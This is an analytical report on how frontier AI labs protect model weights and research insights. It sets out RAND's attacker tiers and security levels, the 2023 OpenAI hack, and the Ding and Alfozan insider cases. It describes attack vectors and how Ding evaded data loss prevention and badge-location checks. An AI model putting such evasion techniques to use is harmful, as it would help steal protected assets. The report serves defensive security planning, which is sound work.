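# Basic security or state-level defenses first at frontier AI labs

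## What the labs protect, from whom, and the two views on spending

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of what they own is information, which a thief can copy without removing the original. Every lab must decide how much to spend on guarding it, and against whom. The ordinary dangers are careless staff, dishonest employees, criminals and badly secured suppliers. The most extreme is the intelligence service of a powerful state, which can spend years on one target. Defenses against the two overlap, but they differ enormously in cost and in the time they take to build. Labs have limited money and security engineers, and their researchers have limited patience for security measures. People who work on the problem disagree about which defenses should come first.

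### What a thief would gain

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by processing huge quantities of data on thousands of specialized chips. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can then run the model without its developer. In 2024 the American research organization RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Sella Nevo and five co-authors on protecting that file. Later writers on AI security have largely adopted the report's vocabulary.

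The report starts with the weights partly for economic reasons. Estimates put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, whereas running a stolen copy would cost about half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo added that the true saving is probably much larger, because direct training costs leave out talent and infrastructure. Both models are now old and training costs were already climbing fast, so these figures are a lower bound. A thief could also run the model without the developer's monitoring and usage limits, which sit on the developer's own servers.

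*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), RAND's sequel, defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems materially better. Examples include a new model architecture, a recipe for cleaning training data, a way of tuning a finished model, and a technique that makes a model cheaper to serve. The term excludes raw data and the weights themselves. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell by half about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose techniques are one year out of date needs nearly three times the computing power for the same result.

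Stolen weights give a thief one model that it can use immediately but that becomes outdated, while stolen insights take longer to use and may improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of tuning a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival that had obtained the core of the method before its publication could have used it to make each generation of its own models more useful, though it would also have needed chips, data and engineers. A thief without these could still sell the method to someone better equipped.

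The two assets also call for different protection. Frontier weights run to terabytes, and few people need to read the whole file, so a lab can keep it on a small number of machines and monitor the data leaving them. An insight may fit in a sentence, and it sits in code, chat messages, slides and people's heads. Participants in RAND's workshop worried that insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A lab may thus reasonably hold its weights to a stricter standard than its insights, and the defenses to put in place first can differ between the two.

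The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. Whether this remained true through 2026 is unconfirmed. There have been new breaches. In April 2026, according to the newsletter post *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Reaching a model is less serious than copying its weights, so that account does not overturn the report's finding.

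The lack of confirmed thefts before 2026 also needs qualification. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked and could not be recovered, and cited press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. A leak can happen without a break-in, which may be why the later review lists no thefts. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of a confirmed theft could therefore mean either that no state had seriously tried or that one had succeeded in secret.

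### RAND's attackers and RAND's levels

The 2024 report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government security officials, industry specialists and lab staff, and lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. An attack vector is a single technique that brings an intruder closer to the weights, and a real operation chains several together. The vectors range from unpatched software, exposed passwords and faulty configuration, through bribery, planted job candidates and vendors with access to information, to eavesdropping on a machine's emissions and military takeover.

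The experts rated how feasible each vector was for each of five tiers of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed a victim with only elementary security, so the scores describe an average technology company and are a poor guide to a well-defended lab. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for the three lower tiers and more than 1 for at least one of the two state tiers. Up to 30 vectors are therefore within reach of non-state attackers. Because RAND defines each tier as having all the capacities of the tiers below it, this count shows that most of the methods available to states are also available to weaker attackers. It doesn't measure how often attackers use a method or how much damage it does.

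RAND calls the tiers operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should withstand it. The figures below are upper bounds for a single operation.

| Attacker tier | People | Time | Budget | What the attacker starts with | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
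| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professional efforts |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals; or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for the insider, legitimate access | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
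| OC4: standard operations of leading cyber institutions | 100, from hacking to human intelligence | One year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | SL4: likely stops most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable institutions | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | SL5: can plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

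An OC4 attacker has only ten times the budget of an OC3 attacker. The larger difference is that an OC4 attacker can tap communications networks and need not fear arrest at home. The two state tiers, OC4 and OC5, differ in frequency. The top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. RAND also used softer wording in its definition of the top security level, which describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to hold.

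SL1 consists of measures that most companies can buy or switch on, such as multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and least privilege (giving staff only the access their work requires). At SL2, a lab keeps the weights on servers and never on laptops, logs every sensitive interaction with them, and reviews its vendors' security. SL3 adds a program to detect insider threats, a requirement that more than one person approve sensitive steps, and a software interface that lets authorized staff use the weights without being able to copy them easily.

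SL4 moves the critical protections from software into hardware. One is confidential computing, in which the processor shields data from the rest of the machine even while processing it. Another is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The limit works because the weights file is so big. At one megabyte per second, copying out one terabyte would take more than eleven days. RAND's experts disagreed about the limit, and some thought it would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use.

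At SL5, weights not used in production are kept on a completely isolated network. Hardware and software come only from the lab or an extremely reliable source, and protection matches what the US government requires for its most sensitive classified information. RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5, and that implementing all the SL5 measures would likely require help from the national security community.

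"Basic security" here means SL1, SL2 and the more ordinary parts of SL3, and "state-level defenses" means SL4 and SL5. Most labs are probably near the boundary between the two. Lisa Thiergart, who works on standards for SL5, gave an estimate in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI. She said that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps some SL4 measures at the most advanced labs. This was her own guess, since the labs do not publish their level.

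The levels are cumulative. The first entry in the SL5 benchmark reads: "The organization has implemented all controls from SL1–SL4." The benchmarks for SL2, SL3 and SL4 open the same way, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also call their own five levels for insights cumulative. The subsumption claim, that a plan to stop a state already includes the basics, is based on these lines. They establish what the requirements are, but a lab working on the most advanced ones may not have completed the basic ones. RAND also describes the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

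An insider is someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, who misuses it. RAND leaves insiders out of the threat that SL2 must meet, but in the same passage calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. It first includes them at OC3, alongside criminal syndicates, because stopping either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures overlap only in part. A lab could therefore complete everything at SL2 and still be vulnerable to a disgruntled researcher with legitimate access.

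The Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading AI developers, instead includes insider-threat detection among the foundations in its *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices. The blog AI Lab Watch argues in *AI companies aren't planning to secure…* that a lab vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders, because an outsider can often hack an insider and use that person's access. RAND similarly says that controls on insiders also hinder intruders who masquerade as staff.

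### The two views

The first view is that labs should close their basic gaps before they spend heavily on more ambitious defenses. This is a reconstruction from several authors, none of whom states the view in full. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, for example, lists a hacker's entry into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, the contractor route to Mythos Preview, and a misconfigured content management system at Anthropic. None of these incidents plainly required the resources of a state. RAND generally recommends that an organization bring the controls of one level to maturity before it invests in the next, because cost and effort rise steeply. Strong protection for one copy of the weights also hardly matters if a less secure copy exists somewhere else. Some of the experts RAND consulted went further and thought the SL3 benchmark sufficient against every attacker. In the 2026 study,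 some specialists with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that acoustic damping and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those who came from intelligence work considered such measures essential against states.

The second view is that labs should plan for the state attacker from the outset, and its holders are easier to identify. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes the stakes in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*. An adversary that steals the file immediately matches years of work and enormous spending, and a terrorist group or rogue state could run the model without any of its safety layers. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach the top level, SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun to write its technical requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. *Implications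 of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the argument about time most plainly. Some components of SL5 do not exist yet, and the author guesses that a list of the software a frontier lab uses daily, much of it from suppliers that SL5 would exclude, would be longer than the post. If such measures take years, a lab that waits until its models are strategically decisive will start too late. Adding the subsumption claim gives the full position, that the state-level plan includes the basics anyway and only its slow parts force an early decision. This position is also partly a reconstruction, since the stakes, the cumulative levels and the lead times come from different authors.

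Few people hold either view in its pure form. Nevo, for example, is the leading advocate of a sprint to SL5, but he is also the first author of the report that recommends finishing one level before paying for the next. The report reconciles these positions by making an exception for organizations that must climb several levels within a few years. It recommends that they identify the advanced measures that cannot be done quickly and start them in parallel with the lower-level ones.

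A wider group of experts mixes the two views in the same way. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank areas of work in AI security by importance and by cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first for importance. A shared hub of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness, followed by specifications for top-tier red-teaming (tests in which hired experts attack the system) and playbooks for responding to incidents.

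The ranking covers the whole field, including governments, so it does not translate into a lab's budget. Some of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming. The paper discloses this conflict and was independently reviewed because of it, but red-teaming's high ranking still deserves a little caution.

### What "first" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "first", which can mean the order in which a lab starts its projects, the order in which it finishes them, or each project's share of the budget.

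If "first" means *started first*, the order depends on lead time. Bengio and colleagues note that a lab could make some security improvements fairly quickly, while securing hardware supply chains and facilities would likely take years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that the top level of security is slow to reach because it requires specialized construction, stringent accreditation, cleared staff and possibly coordination with government. They advise any organization that thinks it may one day need such protection to plan the slowest items now, even if full implementation is years off. That advice holds whether or not those items are the most important, because a slow measure of moderate value may need an earlier start than a quick one of great value.

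If "first" means *finished first*, the basics will almost always come first, because a lab can put most of SL1 and SL2 in place while an architect is still designing a shielded building. Basic controls need upkeep, though, and a lab that checked them off two years ago may have added hundreds of staff, new vendors and new systems since.

If it means *given most of the money*, the state-level measures may well get the larger share even in a lab that has done everything in a sensible order, because they cost more. How much a lab spends on a measure is therefore poor evidence of how urgent the lab considers it.

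Advocates of basic security usually say "first" to mean finished first, while advocates of state-level defenses usually mean started first. Both could therefore approve of a lab that repairs its access controls by December, signs a contract for an isolated facility that same month, and puts 90% of its security spending over the next three years into the facility. The lab would have closed its basic gaps first while starting the slow work on the facility at once.

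In practice, the two kinds of work conflict when they need the same scarce people. An engineer who spends a week designing a hardware interface for the weights can't spend it reviewing contractors' accounts, and researchers who have just accepted one round of restrictions may resist the next. In the 2026 study, the experts who wanted the strictest measures and those who stressed the lost productivity generally did not dispute either the need for the measures or the loss. They disagreed about whether the assets at stake were worth the disruption.

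## The 2023 break-in at OpenAI and the argument it started

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The New York Times made the break-in public in July 2024, citing two anonymous sources who knew about it. Most later coverage relies on that article, which The Star also ran as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

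The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, so the weights were not stolen. The hacker did get information about how the technology was designed, which RAND would class as algorithmic insights. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, the theft probably did not extend to training data, algorithms, results or customer data. That fits the other account only if "algorithms" means working code, since a conversation about a model's design can easily reveal the idea behind an algorithm. The published accounts don't identify the conversations the hacker read, so the loss could have been a few stray remarks or a technique that would take months of research to develop.

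OpenAI's executives told the board about the break-in and told staff at a company-wide meeting in April 2023. They decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They thought the hacker was acting alone and had "no known ties" to any foreign state, so they saw no threat to national security and did not call the FBI. OpenAI later confirmed the incident to Jackson (2024) for *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*. A spokesperson wrote that the company had "identified and fixed the underlying issue".

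The belief about the hacker matters a great deal to the argument that followed, but none of these accounts gives the evidence for it. "No known ties" also leaves open the possibility of ties that had not been discovered. By not reporting the break-in, OpenAI passed up the chance to have the FBI compare it with other intrusions.

### Aschenbrenner's warning and his dismissal

Some employees found the incident more alarming than the executives did. The best known of them became Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on its superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems far smarter than people. According to ITPro, he believed a state such as China could have hacked the messaging systems just as easily. In a memo to the board, he argued that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

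Most retellings make the link between the memo and the break-in seem clearer than it is. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said that he first showed the memo to a few colleagues and managers, and that a "major security incident" a few weeks later prompted him to send it to a couple of board members. The New York Times took this incident to be the forum break-in. But *2023 OpenAI hack revealed* (Hollingworth, 2024) reports that OpenAI told the press it had dealt with the break-in and informed the board before Aschenbrenner joined the company. Either someone has the dates wrong, or Aschenbrenner was talking about a different incident that is missing from the public record.

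OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that the company had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security, which he had shared with three outside researchers after removing a sensitive detail. He called this normal practice at OpenAI at the time. When he asked what in it was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work) by 2027 or 2028.

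Aschenbrenner also said that HR had formally warned him for sending the memo to the board. He said OpenAI told him that this warning was why he was fired rather than warned again. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company appreciated his security concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims, including his description of its security. Aschenbrenner conceded that he had not always been diplomatic. Only he and OpenAI have given accounts of the dismissal.

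He also had a financial interest in the subject. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into…*, describes the hedge fund he launched around the time he published his essays. The fund invests in companies likely to profit from AI and had grown to more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. Yet a longtime specialist in AI governance told Goldman that the essays mostly repackaged common wisdom inside the labs. The argument therefore deserves attention regardless of what one thinks of him.

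### The argument of "Lock Down the Labs"

Aschenbrenner made his full case in June 2024, in the chapter of *Situational Awareness* called "Lock Down the Labs". He starts with how easily weights can be copied, though he concedes that stealing GPT-4's would have gained China little. His worst case is the theft of a later model that can do AI research by itself. A rival could use the stolen copy to build still better models. The United States would then lose any lead it had, along with the extra time to make the technology safe.

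He argues that research secrets matter sooner than weights because labs work out the techniques for a powerful model years before they train it. He assumes that better techniques cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year (half an order of magnitude), which is close to RAND's later figure. A lab that kept two years' worth of such techniques to itself would thus have an advantage equal to ten times the computing power, and four years' worth would equal a hundred times.

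He also expected labs to run out of internet text to train on, and thought a method for getting past this "data wall" would be the most valuable secret. Until a couple of years earlier, labs had published most of their important ideas, which helped others keep up. They had since largely stopped, so he expected leading labs to pull away from their rivals unless their secrets leaked.

He was scathing about how labs guarded these secrets. He said thousands of people had access to the most important ones, with almost no background checks or internal barriers, and researchers chatted about their work at parties in San Francisco. He still thought labs could protect the secrets, because perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need the details of any one breakthrough. Quantitative trading firms face a similar problem and often keep their methods secret for years, even though an employee could ruin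 a firm by talking to a competitor for an hour.

Protecting weights from a state takes longer. Aschenbrenner thought it would require new hardware, new data center designs and repeated rounds of testing and correction, and would probably take many years. If AGI might arrive in three or four years, labs had to begin at once. A lab that started late would have to either press ahead with a model that China could steal or pause until its defenses were ready and risk losing its lead.

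Aschenbrenner did not think labs could manage this alone. An unnamed security expert had estimated that even after an all-out private effort, China would still be likely to get the weights if it made them its top priority, and that only something close to a government project could bring the probability below 10%. Aschenbrenner's list of what such a project would need includes security clearances, data centers guarded like military bases, and rooms built for classified work, where all researchers would have to sit. The list resembles RAND's SL5, and he refers readers to RAND's report.

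Such measures slow research down. Aschenbrenner argued that a 10% slowdown might hurt one lab against its competitors, but that the country would gain if every lab accepted it and kept its secrets. He also expected the government to demand a security crackdown sooner or later, which would disrupt labs far more if they had to start from nothing. Federal and California law also limit staff vetting, since OpenAI cannot refuse to employ people because of their nationality. Matt Knight, then its head of security, told the New York Times that the company needed the best minds and that this came with some risks.

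Patel questioned whether secrecy would gain much. He pointed out that inventors often arrive at the same idea at about the same time, and that everyone already suspected some form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) would get past the data wall. Aschenbrenner answered that American labs could be two years ahead if they locked down their secrets, and that even six months could make a huge difference once AI was speeding up AI research. His argument for secrecy depends on forecasts of how large the lead would be and how fast AI would progress near AGI.

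### The forecasts two years later

It is a fact that weights can be copied. A former employee with a grievance judged that security was poor in 2024, and much of the rest of the argument is prediction.

Aschenbrenner predicted that labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. No lab or government appears to have confirmed a leak on that scale. But the prediction is nearly impossible to check from outside, because someone who copied a research idea might leave no trace, and a lab that noticed might say nothing publicly, as OpenAI did for more than a year after the 2023 break-in.

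His expectation of a lead measured in years looks weaker. In July 2024 the New York Times already described Chinese systems as nearly as powerful as the leading American ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an openly available model that Goldman recalls many people calling a "Sputnik moment". According to *OpenAI Leader*, from the trade publication Tech.co, people commonly believed by August 2026 that open models, many of them Chinese-owned, were only a few months behind the frontier.

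A gap that small is what we would expect if Patel's objection is right. But Aschenbrenner also expected a small gap if labs failed to protect their secrets, because he thought leaks were the most likely way for China to stay competitive. We can't tell from the size of the gap alone which explanation is right. But if rivals are catching up mostly through their own work, guarding techniques will gain a lab less time than Aschenbrenner supposed.

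His prediction that models would soon be far more dangerous in the wrong hands was more accurate. In 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the New York Times that someone else owning the company's latest technology would "probably not" do great harm to society. Two years later, governments were rushing to respond to models that could find security flaws in software. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Trump administration had temporarily restricted OpenAI and Anthropic to keep US adversaries from using their technology. The restrictions also partly bear out his forecast that the government would step in, but they fall well short of the permanent, military-style security he had in mind.

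The remaining forecasts are unresolved. The year he gave for AGI, 2027, has not arrived. He guessed that state-proof security would take "many years", and later work on the SL5 standard replaces that guess with more detailed estimates.

A lab can have good reason to start early even if the forecasts contain some errors, because a real chance that models become decisive before the defenses are ready is enough. A later date for AGI makes the work less urgent, but a lab would have to be quite confident of that date to justify waiting.

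### An ordinary weakness and a feared state

The facts that best support putting basic security first are that OpenAI fixed the weakness itself and thought a single private person had exploited it. Both suggest the kind of flaw that access limits, patching and logging are meant to prevent. This is only an inference, because OpenAI did not identify the flaw in its statement, and even a brilliant attack may depend on a mistake that is easy to fix afterwards. The break-in also shows the limits of a plan centered on the weights, since the hacker could still have read the forum if OpenAI had kept its weights on a completely isolated network.

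Advocates of state-level defenses can also cite the break-in. The hacker took research discussions, which Aschenbrenner considered the most urgent asset to protect, and a state could apparently have taken them without using its best methods. Fixing one flaw would not have stopped a determined intelligence service from looking for another. In 2026, outsiders got into staff messages at Anthropic. Aschenbrenner's plan would have covered the forum as well as the weights, because it extended to the rooms and networks where researchers work. A state-level plan limited to the weights would have left the forum exposed.

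Aschenbrenner wanted both basic security and state-level defenses. He wrote that there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit", and that labs would be much safer from ordinary Chinese economic espionage if they copied the practices of secretive hedge funds or protected their secrets as Google protects customer data. He thought private companies could do this without the government, but would then have to tighten security further, with government help, as China came to take AGI more seriously.

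## Insiders at Google and OpenAI

The hacker who read OpenAI's forum in 2023 had to break in first, but Linwei Ding at Google and Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI were employees, so controls that keep outsiders out offered little protection against them. A jury has convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and the claims that prosecutors and OpenAI have made about him remain allegations.

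### Ding's year of copying

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centers, where the company trains its AI models and serves them to users. The job gave him access to confidential documents about the chips, the machines that hold them, and the system that divides work among thousands of chips. From May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023, he copied this material to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors put the number of files at more than 500 in the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) and more than 1,000 in its *Superseding Indictment* (2025). The trade secrets in the case were hardware and software designs, not model weights, and would have helped a competitor build a data center to train its own models.

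Google already had several of the controls that RAND places at its lower security levels. According to the Department of Justice, it required two-factor authentication, logged file transfers to services such as Dropbox, and restricted sensitive documents to staff whose jobs involved them. It also ran data loss prevention software, which monitors for confidential data leaving the network. Prosecutors had a reason to describe these measures generously, because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to guard it. Still, the measures they listed are specific and go beyond the minimum.

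Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company MacBook, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. This evaded Google's data loss prevention system, according to the Department of Justice's March 2024 press release, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Prosecutors did not explain why it worked, but such software often recognizes a document by its label or digital fingerprint, and a newly made PDF would have neither. Restricting the documents to people who needed them didn't help, because Ding was one of them.

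Less than a month after his first upload, Ding received emails from the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young company developing software to speed up machine learning. According to the emails, the chief executive had offered him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. Ding spent five months in China from late October 2022 and met potential investors for Rongshu there. By the end of May 2023 he had founded a second company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build a system for managing clusters of AI chips. He sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that mentioned the team's experience with Google's platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". His contract with Google forbade competing work, but he never told Google about either company.

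### Three weeks in December

On December 2, 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to another personal account, and this time Google noticed. A Google investigator questioned him on December 8. Ding said he had wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He then signed a statement saying he had searched his accounts and devices and permanently deleted any non-public information from his job.

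That same day, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his office building in the United States, as the employee had done on December 4 and 6. The employee later told Google that Ding had asked for the scans to make it seem he was at work. Google automatically limited the network access of staff who traveled to China, which gave Ding a motive to hide where he was. The company also had an alert that triggered when an employee's badge and network login appeared in different places. If Ding logged in from a Chinese network address on those days, the scans should have triggered it, but the indictment does not state whether they did.

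Google's investigators didn't find the earlier uploads until about December 29, after they learned that Ding had pitched Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing. They then cut off his access, locked his laptop, searched his network history and watched the footage from the entrance. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7. The FBI searched his home on January 6.

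The delay probably mattered. According to trial evidence summarized in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft*, Ding downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He sent his resignation on December 26, so he had already signed the statement about deleting everything when he downloaded them. If the investigator had searched a year or two of his upload history on December 8, Google could have locked him out before the download.

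The data loss prevention system was therefore the control that failed, and the follow-up to its first useful warning was also weak. The alert about the December upload, the news from Beijing and the logs together exposed Ding. Just over 19 months passed between his first upload and the discovery of the main theft, and for most of that time the evidence was in Google's own records.

### A conviction for theft but not for espionage

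On January 29, 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions on August 20, as reported in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding had such knowledge or intent between May 2022 and April 2023, when he was copying the files.

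The dates in the indictment make it hard for prosecutors to show that Ding meant to help the Chinese government when he took designs in 2022. Their main evidence of such an interest comes from November and December 2023, and includes his application to a state-sponsored talent program in Shanghai and a Zhisuan memo about selling services to government agencies. Ding may have stolen the designs for a startup and decided only later that the state would make a good customer.

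On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*, but the judge exceeded it because he thought it understated the seriousness of the crime. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. These penalties seem unlikely to deter someone who expects to build a company on the stolen designs, so a lab can't rely much on the courts to prevent theft.

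Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him, as Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. The administration thus still treats the theft as a matter between states, although the trial judge found no adequate proof that Ding meant it as one. For now, the case is evidence of what an ambitious employee can take without a government's help.

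### The recorder behind the television

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. OpenAI's leaders used the room for meetings and for briefing government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

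The conference room had no security camera when the recorder was planted. Cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, although he was not authorized to enter it or attend meetings there. According to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to study the device and identify the employee who planted it.

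OpenAI has not explained that step in detail, but the criminal complaint suggests how someone could have made the connection. Between September 24 and 30, someone using a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's spouse asked for help building, hiding and remotely accessing a continuous audio recorder. Some of the prompts concerned the device in the conference room and included its unique network address, according to Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device*.

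OpenAI then installed a camera. On October 5 it recorded Alfozan entering the room and looking behind the television, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. That day he also left a bag unattended in another room. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder. The FBI arrested him on October 9. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) gives the charge as "using or endeavoring to use" a device to intercept oral communications. A grand jury indicted him on that charge on October 27, according to World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴*, and he faces up to five years in prison.

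OpenAI at first believed that the recorder had been in place for only about two days. In late November, prosecutors said they had found more than 160 hours of recordings on Alfozan's laptop, covering dozens of meetings over three weeks in September, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report that draws on the Financial Times. At least one of the meetings was between OpenAI and a foreign government. If this account is correct, the recording had gone on for weeks before anyone found the device.

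Prosecutors also say that Alfozan uploaded some recordings to Dropbox and made AI-generated transcripts, which he sorted by date. In the same filing, they said many of the recordings contain "what may be trade secrets", according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. In October OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Even so, the recordings could expose the research and product plans that people discussed in the meetings.

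An unauthorized employee got into the room because the first control failed, whether that was a lock, a badge reader or a colleague who should have questioned him. The missing camera made him harder to identify. According to Antena 3, a routine check found the recorder. The new camera and the bag strengthened the case against him, and he was arrested nine days after the discovery.

OpenAI called the recorder sophisticated, while Antena 3 called it rudimentary. Both descriptions could be fair, because a cheap recorder can encrypt its memory card. But OpenAI had an incentive to call it sophisticated, because the company looks better if the bug in its boardroom was hard to find.

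### What prosecutors say about Saudi Arabia

Prosecutors have alleged that Alfozan had contacts with Saudi officials, but they have not charged him with working for the Saudi state. They described the contacts mainly in arguments against bail. In an October 18 filing, they wrote that he was in frequent touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in the kingdom. According to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, prosecutors wrote in the same filing that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both.

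Other details point toward Saudi Arabia but don't settle the question. Prosecutors say Alfozan searched an internal OpenAI tool for information about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, the kingdom's state-backed AI company. They also say he had been in contact with the minister, who attended a roundtable Alfozan hosted in September. After the arrest, the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his bail and promised not to issue him travel documents, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. A government might do that for an agent or for a well-known citizen in trouble abroad.

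Alfozan's lawyers say the government has produced no evidence that he acted for Saudi intelligence, and they portray him as an overly curious tinkerer. They note that he had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview scheduled for November 6. Prosecutors answer that he had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh for October 12. On October 19, Judge Alex Tse ordered him held as a flight risk.

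When Alfozan asked again for release in late November, the request went to Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case. Chhabria had already expressed doubt about keeping Alfozan in custody without evidence for a more serious charge, Engadget reported. His ruling on Ding suggests that evidence of contacts with a government, or even of a wish to do business with it, may not be enough to prove that someone stole information for its benefit.

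### Applicants with false identities

Ding and Alfozan applied for their jobs under their own names, but some applicants use false ones. In a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic said that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on employees after they joined. Anthropic described the false applicants as something that had already happened, which is stronger evidence than a warning about a possible danger. Such warnings are often weak evidence because companies fill these filings with them, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits.

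An ordinary commercial background check is poorly suited to catching an applicant who uses another real person's name and history. The checking company usually confirms an identity number, searches for criminal convictions, and verifies degrees and earlier jobs. The impostor's application will match these records because they are genuine. To catch the impostor, the lab must establish that the person on the video call is the person in the records, for example by inspecting identity documents face to face and speaking to former colleagues who can recognize the applicant.

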